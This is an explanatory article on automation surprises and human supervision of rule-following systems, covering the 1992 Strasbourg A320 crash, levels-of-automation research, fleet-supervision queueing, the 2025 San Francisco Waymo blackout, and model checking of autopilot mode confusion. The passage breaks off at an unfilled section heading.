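# Automation surprises and the human oversight of rule-following systems

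## What an automation surprise is and what a supervisor is asked to do

An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor did expect. The supervisor is the person who monitors the system and has to step in when something goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took up the term in the 1990s, mainly to describe what happened to airline pilots once computers had entered the cockpit. Many of the systems involved are rule-following systems, whose responses people fixed in advance by writing rules. Examples include autopilots, plant controllers, many trading programs and some air-defence systems. A rule-following system can surprise its supervisor even when it carries out its rules correctly.

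### The Strasbourg accident of 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a wooded mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile in France, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It was dark, the aircraft was in cloud and the autopilot was flying. The published approach called for a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute at that speed, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) traced the most likely explanations to the two-digit descent setting shown in a small cockpit display.

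The A320's autopilot could control a descent in two ways. In one mode, pilots set a compass heading and a vertical speed, and "33" in the display window meant 3,300 feet per minute. In the other, they set a track over the ground and a descent angle, and "3.3" meant 3.3 degrees. Pilots used the same knob and window for vertical speed and descent angle, and letters about a third the size of the digits showed which applied. The button that switched modes was some distance away, in the middle of the panel.

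The commission could not establish the reason for the steep descent "with any degree of certainty", but it considered two explanations quite probable. In the first, the captain believed he had selected the descent angle. He had either forgotten to switch modes or pressed the wrong button, an identical one, beside the knob, for changing the altitude reading between feet and metres. In the second, he knew that the autopilot was holding a vertical speed but dialled in the figure from his briefing without thinking about its units. In both, he entered a figure calculated as an angle, and the autopilot used it as a vertical speed. The commission thought an electronic fault in the panel very unlikely but could not exclude it.

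The aircraft hit the ground 58 seconds after it began its descent. The vertical speed indicator must have turned amber with about 40 seconds left. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed that the airspeed was too high and put out the airbrakes, which addressed the excess speed but not its cause. Nine nautical miles from the radio beacon, the aircraft was some 550 feet below the minimum height for that point, and neither pilot called out the check. Two seconds later the captain remarked that they would have to watch that "it" did not descend; the commission could not tell whether he meant the aircraft. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that guides the pilot along the commanded path, was reassuringly centred because the autopilot was holding exactly the commanded rate of descent.

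After a late change of plan and a turn that came out too tight, both pilots were busy correcting the aircraft's sideways position while they lowered the flaps and landing gear. They were also new to the type, the captain with 162 hours on it and the co-pilot with 61. The commission also cited the crew's sparse cross-checking, the lack of a ground proximity warning system, and displays that worked well in normal conditions but gave too weak a warning to a crew that had made this kind of error. Although it could not demonstrate that the cockpit layout had caused the crash, it recommended showing the target value on the main flight display, in units that nobody could misread. It did so partly because instructors saw such slips fairly often in training, and incident reports suggested that crews in service left one undetected for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours.

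### How a surprise develops

The two Strasbourg settings are examples of modes, which determine how a machine behaves and interprets inputs. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. If the captain believed that he had selected the descent angle, he made a mode error. If he dialled the briefed figure from habit, he was right about the mode but entered the wrong number. The shared window made both errors easy to make and hard to notice.

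Modes can also change without anybody touching a control. With the flaps where the Strasbourg crew had set them, the autopilot would have left vertical-speed mode automatically at 204 knots. The aircraft stayed below that speed, so this didn't happen. But an indirect mode change, which the machine makes by its own rules without a direct command, is a common source of surprise. To anticipate it, a pilot needs an accurate mental model, which is the supervisor's understanding of how the machine works, used to predict what it will do.

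Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, combined their own studies of airline crews, including sessions in full flight simulators, with pilot surveys and incident reports. They describe a surprise as the end of a process that begins with a mismatch between what the crew thinks the machine is set up to do and its actual setup. A wrong input or an indirect mode change may cause the mismatch, which has no visible effect at first. Then the aircraft passes the point where it should have begun its descent, or flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, as an MD-88 airliner did in one well-known case. This is when pilots first ask what the machine is doing and how they got into this mode, two questions that Woods and Sarter heard repeatedly.

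In their account, surprise is most likely when the machine acts without an immediately preceding command from the user, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the machine is doing and will do next is weak. Strasbourg fits the last two conditions well. The A320 was the first aircraft with an automatic descent-angle mode, so no pilot had used one on an older type, and the main flight display did not show the vertical target. The first condition fits badly, since the fatal descent followed directly from a command the captain had just given. The three conditions are therefore best read as factors that raise the risk of a surprise, not as requirements that must all be met.

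The same studies found that crews usually discover the mismatch from the behaviour of the aircraft, not from the displays that indicate the state of the automation. They therefore learn of the problem only after it has begun to have effects, and the time they have to recover depends on how much height or distance remains. There is no clear sign that the crew at Strasbourg ever discovered the mismatch.

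People disagree about how to describe such events. Designers often told Woods and Sarter that the equipment had performed as designed, and one critic in the industry wrote of "clear misuse of automation" in crashes of trouble-free aircraft. They are often right about the hardware. Woods and Sarter reply that a mode error takes both a person who loses track of the mode and a device in which the same input can have different meanings. They object as firmly to blaming the designer as to blaming the pilot. To settle a given case, one would ask whether other competent people make the same slip on the same equipment. The training and incident record suggests that they did with the A320's descent knob. Woods and Sarter also stress that most such slips end harmlessly, because experienced crews catch them or because nothing else goes wrong at the same time.

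### What automation leaves for people to do

Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London was among the psychologists whose work the Strasbourg commission found useful. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published nearly a decade before the crash, argued that automating a process can add to the problems of its human operators. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some of her examples from the cockpit.

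She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these remaining tasks because people are good at them. The operators must monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

Monitoring is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1950 that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a nearly eventless source for no more than about half an hour. Engineers therefore have to use automatic alarms to detect rare faults, and somebody then has to notice when an alarm stops working. She observed that the traditional remedy of making operators keep a written log does little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what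 they are.

Taking over is also hard because manual control skills fade without use. An experienced operator who controls a plant by hand can bring it to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when they have to take over. Unused knowledge also becomes harder to recall. In addition, someone who is controlling a process has an up-to-date picture of its state, based on their recent predictions and decisions. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn. A person who must take over within seconds has no such picture. The call to take over usually comes when the process is already behaving oddly, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

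Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor of a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more precise criteria, so no person can check in real time that the computer is applying its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the purpose, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

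That conclusion is too strong for some systems. At Strasbourg, the crew could have found the error without redoing the autopilot's calculations. The approach chart gave minimum heights at nine and seven nautical miles from the beacon, and comparing the first of these with the altimeter would have exposed the error, though with under 20 seconds to spare. A slower supervisor can check a faster machine if there is a simple, independent standard for the result and the check comes early enough to prevent the damage. Otherwise, the argument still holds. Bainbridge accepted that plants that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build such a plant if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in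 training.

### Situation awareness and the loop

Bainbridge's running picture of the process resembles what later researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an American human factors engineer, gave the most widely used definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The levels help to identify where a supervisor's awareness failed. The Strasbourg captain perceived that his airspeed was too high. His use of the airbrakes suggests that he did not understand why, and nothing on the voice recorder indicates that either pilot foresaw where the descent would end.

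People who have handed a task to a machine tend to do worse when they must take it back than people who were doing it all along. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem, where the "loop" is the control engineer's term for the cycle of sensing a state, deciding on a correction, and acting. Lost situation awareness and faded skill each explain part of the problem, and experimenters have measured both.

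A supervisor is formally "in the loop" when the machine cannot complete its cycle without their action or approval, and "on the loop" when it runs the cycle alone while they watch and can intervene. The Strasbourg crew had both roles at once with the same autopilot. The captain was in the loop for the aircraft's sideways movement because he kept choosing new headings to bring it onto the approach line. He was on the loop for the descent once he had set the knob, but the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission found that both pilots had stopped monitoring the descent.

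A person whose approval a machine requires at every step is formally in the loop, but if they approve each step without looking, they may know no more about the process than someone in another room. A rule that puts a person in the loop therefore gives them authority without ensuring that they know enough to use it.

### What automation gives in return

Woods and Sarter acknowledge that cockpit automation has made flying safer and more economical, so none of this is an argument for flying by hand. The aircraft in the Strasbourg inquiry lacked a ground proximity warning system, which is itself an automatic device that follows fixed rules. The commission regarded its absence as the loss of one last chance to alert the crew.

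Flying in highly automated aircraft is also very safe. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) reported in July 2026 that scheduled airlines had 85 accidents on 38 million flights in 2025, or 2.2 accidents per million departures, with 0.11 fatal accidents per million. The four fatal accidents killed 387 people, 260 of them in a single crash. Only one accident in 2025 was of the Strasbourg kind, in which a crew unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground, but it accounted for more than a tenth of the year's deaths. A single year is weak evidence of a trend, since ICAO (2025) reported an overall rate of 2.56 for 2024 and only 1.87 for 2023. The figures also don't show how much automation contributes, because ICAO does not report its effect separately, and training, maintenance, air traffic control and the lessons of past accidents all changed along with the autopilot.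 But any harm that automation surprises do to airline passengers today is included in these totals, so the totals are an upper limit on that harm.

Experiments offer a more direct comparison, and their results depend on the task. Bainbridge cites work by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young in which overall control was better by hand when there was a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In a study by Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse, pilots with an autopilot reported planning ahead less deeply when the surrounding conditions were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. They probably planned more deeply in an emergency because the autopilot had relieved them of the steering and left them free to think about the fault.

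## Dividing the work between machine and person

Designers of a supervised system first decide which parts of the work the machine will do. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were planning research on air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better, so that designers could assign each task to whichever was better at it. They judged that people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases, and exercising judgement. They judged that machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. The list became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are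 better at".

### Objections to Fitts's list

Fitts's group recognised that such comparisons would require a research programme to measure human performance. More than thirty years later, Price wrote in a 1985 review that the necessary data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning quote him in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, along with Jordan, who suspected in 1963 that faulty concepts, rather than a lack of facts, were holding the field back.

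A deeper objection is that automating a task changes the work that remains. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that the list was "no longer sufficient", because it does not cover how person and computer fit together or how to maintain the person's skill and motivation. She described a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer's answers added to their load. At one automated plant she knew of, the night crew went back to manual control unless a manager was there.

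Even a strength that the list credits to people can mislead a designer. Some versions include "graceful degradation", meaning that people's performance declines gradually under strain instead of collapsing. Bainbridge warned against building this quality into machines and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a supervisor can easily miss a gradual decline.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a general form of this objection in 2002. They called it a myth that a designer can substitute a machine for a person at one task without changing the rest of the system. In their view, a new machine creates new and often unanticipated human strengths and weaknesses, so designers should ask how people and the machine will work together. At Strasbourg, the crew chose the descent and the autopilot held it at a steady rate, a division of work that matches Fitts's list. The fatal error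 occurred in passing the crew's choice to the autopilot, a task that did not exist when pilots flew by hand.

Comparing the abilities of people and machines is still useful despite this objection. It rules out, for example, having a person adjust an aircraft's control surfaces many times a second for eight hours. But it only narrows the choice, and a designer still has to work out what kind of job the tasks left to the person would make together.

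### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's list treats each task as belonging either to the person or to the machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, described a range of arrangements in between. Their ten levels of automation, in the simplified form that later researchers usually cite, are:

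1. The machine offers no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The machine offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
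10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Level 5 of the scale is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. Most of the scale concerns decisions, but a machine can also gather information, interpret it or carry out an action. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed a model with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a machine can do much of the analysis without making any decisions. The model has since spread beyond control rooms and cockpits. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) applies it to office software, where a sales dashboard presents information and an expert system recommends a decision.

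The A320 at Strasbourg shows how the model applies to a single machine. Acquisition was almost entirely automatic, with sensors measuring height, speed and rate of descent. Analysis was divided between the autopilot, which compared the actual rate of descent with the target, and the pilots, who had to compare the aircraft's height with the minimum heights on the chart. Deciding was also divided. The crew chose the mode and the target number, and the autopilot continuously worked out how far to raise or lower the nose. Had the aircraft been faster, the autopilot could also have left vertical-speed mode under its own rules, without the crew's approval. In the last stage, action, the autopilot moved the control surfaces while the crew lowered the flaps and landing gear.

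A single level for "the automation" would hide all of this, a problem airlines found in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several operators that had trained pilots to think of automation as a fixed sequence of levels. These airlines later dropped the sequence because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle in combinations that have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker who had spent several meetings reviewing the levels with colleagues asked whether anybody in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes.

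These complaints apply most strongly to a single ladder of levels. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that giving each stage or function its own level would address many of them, but they see a serious drawback. As the description becomes more detailed, it comes closer to describing one particular machine and is less useful for making predictions about the next one.

### What happens to performance as automation increases

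A designer who uses the levels to choose between two designs needs to know how people perform under each. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the 18 experiments they found that compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree means a higher level within a stage, automation of a later stage, or both. They expected more automation to bring better results while the machine worked and worse results when it stopped. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

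Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome. They treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. Tau is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

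| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown, when the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. With more automation, performance after a breakdown fell in five of nine experiments, and awareness fell in five of eleven but rose in two. The drop in workload was only borderline significant, and in two experiments people reported more work under higher automation. The contrast between routine work and breakdowns was more consistent. In eight of the nine experiments that measured both, automation was related more favourably to routine performance than to performance after a breakdown.

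The losses seemed to grow when automation went from analysis to decision, as when a machine that tells a doctor what is probably wrong with a patient also chooses the treatment. In six experiments that included both kinds of automation, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that choosing actions for themselves keeps people's knowledge of the situation fresh, and that they lose this benefit when the machine chooses for them.

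The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured how people performed after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who both co-wrote the meta-analysis, had worked on both. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), an experiment on the release of weapons, gives some independent support for leaving the decision with a person, though it did not measure recovery from a breakdown. When the computer found and identified the target but the pilot kept the final decision to fire, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation, and their tracking was better than when they did everything by hand.

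Onnasch and her colleagues found no middle level of automation that was best, because each further step seemed to add some risk. An earlier experiment by Endsley and Kiris had encouraged the view that such a level exists. Onnasch and her colleagues gave the narrower advice to keep people involved in deciding and acting where taking over after a breakdown is a serious concern.

### The dispute over trained crews

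Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have run experiments together in nuclear control-room simulators for many years, doubt that these results apply to complex workplaces. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In the other four, Jamieson and Skraaning found almost nothing resembling the lumberjack effect. More automation improved routine performance in an experiment with airline pilots, worsened it in one with military personnel, and made no difference in the remaining two, one of which used air traffic controllers. None of the four showed a loss of awareness or worse performance after a breakdown, though not all of them measured these outcomes. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) trace their loss of faith to a series of simulator studies that began in 1997.

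Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computer system that guided them through the steps. It had a manual setting and three increasing degrees of automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they report that awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction, while workload and performance on the failure task did not change detectably. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones.

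Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their main objection was that the simulated fault was in the plant, when it should have been in the automation. A valve stuck open in the pressure relief system, but the computerised procedures kept working. An aid that helps crews manage faults might well improve their response to a fault if the aid itself keeps working.

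They also questioned the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference, and it could not compare routine work with failures because it did not measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the lumberjack pattern.

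In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusions. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they used three aviation safety events to argue that the usual definition of automation failure is too narrow. Experiments mostly study a machine that suddenly stops working or gives a wrong answer for no visible reason. In actual use, a sound program may act on false sensor data, or two sound programs may work against each other.

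Neither the simulator study nor the meta-analysis settles whether trained crews suffer from the lumberjack effect, because the simulator study's measures could have missed it and the meta-analysis contains too little evidence about such crews. The argument about definitions matters more for automation surprises than the argument about statistics. At Strasbourg the autopilot kept working and did what its settings required, whereas the tests of manual performance in the meta-analysis involved a complete breakdown, after which participants had to do the task by hand. Detecting that a working machine has the wrong target is a different task, and these experiments provide little evidence about it.

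### Weighing gains against losses

If more automation does bring both a routine gain and a larger loss on failure, a designer can compare them as expected values. Let p be the chance that the machine fails on a given occasion, G the gain from the more automated design when it works, and L the additional loss when it fails. The design gains G on a fraction 1 − p of occasions and loses L on a fraction p. More automation therefore pays when

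(1 − p)G > pL,

which is the same as p < G/(G + L).

In an invented example, a chemical plant is considering a controller that chooses its own corrections instead of recommending them to an operator. It would save £200 on each batch that ran without a failure. If it failed, the operator would take longer to recover than under the present arrangement, which would cost an extra £50,000. With one failure in 1,000 batches, the expected gain is about £200 per batch and the expected loss is £50, so the controller saves money on average. With one failure in 100, the gain is £198 and the loss is £500, so it loses money. The plant would break even at about one failure in 251 batches.

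The owners could also try to reduce L, the additional cost of a failure. If regular practice cut L to £15,000, the controller would be worth using even with one failure in 100 batches, because the expected gain of £198 per batch would exceed the expected loss of £150. The practice would have to cost less than the £48 difference per batch.

The numbers in this calculation are hard to find. The meta-analysis cannot supply G or L, because its rankings have no units. The failure rate is hardest to estimate for rare events, and records of broken parts leave out the surprises that working machines produce. The values of p and L are also not independent. A machine that seldom fails gives its supervisor less practice and less reason to watch, so a lower p may bring a higher L. An average also treats one catastrophe as equal to many small losses with the same total, which owners and regulators may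 reasonably refuse to do.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Keeping a person in the decision has a cost in staff, and that cost depends on how often the machines ask. Suppose that λ requests arrive each minute, each takes s minutes to answer, and c supervisors are on duty. The requests create λs minutes of work every minute, so on average they occupy λs people. Each supervisor's load, the fraction of time they are busy, is

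λs/c.

If the load is above 1, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them and a queue grows. Queues also form below 1 because requests arrive unevenly, and delays become long as the load approaches 1.

A hypothetical company runs 800 driverless vehicles, and each needs human help once every 100 minutes. That makes 8 requests a minute. If each request takes half a minute to handle, the work keeps 4 people busy, or one for every 200 vehicles. If the request rate rises tenfold, the same fleet needs 40 people.

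Suppose the company has five supervisors on duty, which gives a comfortable load of 0.8 on a normal day, when the tenfold rise comes. They can answer 10 requests a minute, but 80 arrive. If each vehicle stops until it gets an answer, about 440 are waiting after ten minutes and 665 after half an hour. The queue stops growing when 700 vehicles, seven-eighths of the fleet, are standing in the road. Stopped vehicles make no further requests, and the 100 still moving, which now each ask every ten minutes, make only the 10 requests a minute that the supervisors can handle. Each request then takes about 70 minutes to clear.

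When vehicles run into unrelated difficulties, their requests for help spread out over the day, and a few spare staff can absorb the variation. The danger is an event that affects every vehicle at once, because the requests then arrive together and the spare staff may not be enough.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes driverless taxis that treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that their choice is safe. People wrote this protocol, although much of a driverless car's software is learned from data. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation created a backlog. The backlog delayed some answers,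 which added to the congestion.

The cars performed all four stages, acquiring information, analysing it, proposing a decision and carrying it out, but the protocol sometimes required a person to approve the decision before the car acted. The staff could not drive a waiting car away themselves. Remote operators advise the car but do not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

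The order of events fits the queue calculation. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing that the cars got through the early stages of the blackout without many problems, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening, he said, they were reaching more dark junctions and sending more requests, which increasingly overloaded the system. Such a system can seem to work well until its load nears 1, when a further rise in requests produces long delays.

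Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, a Waymo spokesman confirmed 62 manual retrievals by the company's roadside staff or tow trucks, and two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, noted that Waymo attributed the slow hotline answers to the same surge in the cars' requests for help, which meant that those requests also delayed emergency workers who needed a car moved.

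Nobody outside Waymo can check the calculation, because the company's account omits the number of requests, the time each took and the number of staff on duty. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that when officials asked in January 2026 for the number of stalled cars and a timeline, a Waymo representative declined, citing trade secrets. The company's explanation is plausible, and the long hold times support it, but other causes probably contributed, since traffic was already heavy and police officers were directing some junctions by hand.

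In San Francisco, some stopped cars blocked others, which the calculation did not allow for. In its invented example, a stopped vehicle holds up no others and even reduces the flow of requests, because it sends no new ones while it waits. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that staff may have to free certain cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each one as independent. A blocked car may also need help that it would not otherwise have needed. One request can therefore lead to more, and the simple formula probably understates the number of staff required.

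The formula shows that a company can put more people on duty, shorten each request, or have the machines send fewer requests. It can also make waiting less harmful, as Waymo did late in the event by telling its cars to pull over and park. For the future, Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It had adopted the confirmation protocol out of caution early on, when it had fewer cars. After the blackout, it began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

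This moves part of the decision from person to machine. It shortens the queue and will probably improve routine performance, but it also removes a human check when a car has misjudged a junction. The value of that check depends on how often staff corrected a car's proposal instead of confirming it. If they almost never did, the company has lost little, but Waymo's account does not include this figure.

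Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and telephone networks as well as traffic lights, so the cars might request help for many more reasons just when fewer people could respond. Data on power cuts would do little to reduce those requests. A convincing test would have to assume that most of the fleet requests help at once, and establish where the cars would stop if nobody replied.

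## Searching the rules for surprises before the system is used

Once designers have written the rules a machine will follow, they can search those rules for likely surprises before anybody uses the machine. One way is model checking, in which a computer searches every reachable state of a simplified version of the system for one that breaks a stated requirement. A few researchers tried it on cockpits in the late 1990s, when engineers were already using it routinely on chip designs and communication protocols. Many pilots at the time had trouble with modes. In an Australian survey published in 1999, 73% of the pilots who responded had selected a wrong mode by accident, and 61% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them.

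John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, was among the first to search for automation surprises with model checking. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) compares the method with the usual practice of having test pilots fly a simulator. A test pilot behaves more like an airline pilot than any mathematical description does, but a test programme covers only a small fraction of the ways pilots and automation might interact. Model checking uses a crude description of the pilot but covers every case. Experience with hardware suggested to Rushby that searching all of a simplified system generally finds more problems than searching part of the real one. He had no comparable evidence from cockpits and proposed the method as an addition to simulator trials.

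### Two sets of states, side by side

A state is a list of the settings that matter at one moment, and a transition is a rule for moving to another state when some event occurs. A hall light with two switches has four states because each switch can be up or down. Every flip of a switch is a transition. An autopilot has more states, and some of its transitions happen without a person's command, such as when the aircraft reaches a certain height.

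An analyst can write the supervisor's mental model in the same form. This model usually has fewer states than the machine, because people leave out details they don't need. A missing state is not a fault in itself. The analyst checks whether it matters by feeding the same events to both descriptions and looking for a point where they diverge.

*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives a small example of a machine with four modes and a user who knows of three. If the user presses button *a* four times, the machine responds as expected each time. If the user presses *a*, *b*, *a*, *a*, the first unexpected response comes at the fourth press, although the machine diverged from the user's mental model at the second. Woods and Sarter found the same delay in airline crews. A search that compares states can catch the mismatch at the second press.

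### A climb that did not stop at 5,000 feet

Rushby's main example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA reported five cases in which a crew missed an assigned altitude.

In one case, the crew had broken off an approach and levelled at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet in the altitude window, which armed the altitude capture function, and chose a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the button for a climb at constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level off. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, and the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said. He pressed the altitude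 hold button and switched off the automatic throttle, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded.

The captain's explanation was wrong. The capture had armed when he set the altitude, and the autopilot had later disarmed it by its own rules. In Rushby's simplified version of those rules, the autopilot has four pitch modes, which determine how it climbs or holds its height:

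- In vertical speed mode, it climbs at the rate the pilot has set.
- In airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed the pilot has set.
- In levelling-off mode, labelled ALT CAP, it follows a smooth curve to the selected altitude.
- In altitude hold mode, it stays at its present height.

Altitude capture, labelled ALT, is a separate setting that can be armed or disarmed. While it is armed, the aircraft will climb only as far as the selected altitude. As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot enters levelling-off mode without a command and disarms the capture. This is normally harmless, because levelling-off mode will end the climb. But if the pilot then selects vertical speed or airspeed, the autopilot leaves levelling-off mode and nothing limits the climb. The only sign of this vulnerability is that a small window on the mode display, which had read ALT, goes blank.

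The pilot's model is simpler. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) gives it three states: holding altitude, capture active and capture not active. An active capture lasts until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it, and getting near the altitude does not change the state. A pilot might know that a levelling-off mode exists but regard it as the way the machine carries out the capture.

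The two descriptions agree if the pilot believes a capture is active exactly when the machine is going to stop the climb. Rushby wrote this requirement as

pilot believes capture active = (capture armed OR pitch mode is levelling off),

where both sides must be true or both false. His program had six rules, four for things the pilot can do and two for getting near the altitude and arriving at it. A search tool called Murφ, from Stanford University, applied the rules in every possible order. It found a violation in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

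| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Machine will stop the climb | Pilot believes capture active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

No sequence of one or two events breaks the requirement, so this is the shortest possible failure. Its events match those of the simulator flight, in the same order, except that it omits the captain's brief use of airspeed mode. Rushby noted that he did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot. He wanted to demonstrate a method, and the incident gave him a known fault to look for.

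### Changing the rule, the display or the manual

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and Palmer had already found this fault by examining the rules by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude and went into altitude hold. A pilot who selected vertical speed while the aircraft was levelling off would then change only how it got to 5,000 feet.

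Rushby made this change, ran the search again and found a new mismatch. If the pilot armed the capture and then selected altitude hold on the way up, the machine now disarmed the capture, even though the pilot would still expect the next climb to stop. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but they had not reported this one. Rushby changed the rule so that altitude hold only suspended the capture. In the third search, he found that pressing the capture button a second time during levelling-off would disarm the capture, but the aircraft would keep levelling off. He then made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and he found no mismatch in the fourth search in any of the seven states the system could reach.

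That last result assumes that the pilot always knows when pressing the button did nothing. In Rushby's program, the rule that makes the autopilot ignore the button also prevents the press from changing the simulated pilot's belief. A real pilot who thought he had cancelled the capture would still be surprised when the aircraft levelled off.

Rushby also tried adding a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at any moment, and a light that was on whenever the capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before each action, the pilot's belief matched the machine's state after every action. Checking the light would also have removed the mismatch in the table, because the light would have gone out as the aircraft got near. But the MD-88 already had a similar indication, the window that went blank, and the captain had a tenth of a second to notice it.

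The easiest repair is to change the manual rather than the machine. The manual could include a warning that selecting a new rate of climb after the autopilot has begun to level off cancels the altitude limit. This adds the missing state to the pilot's model, which then matches the machine's behavior for as long as the pilot remembers the warning.

### How rarely used rules drop out of memory

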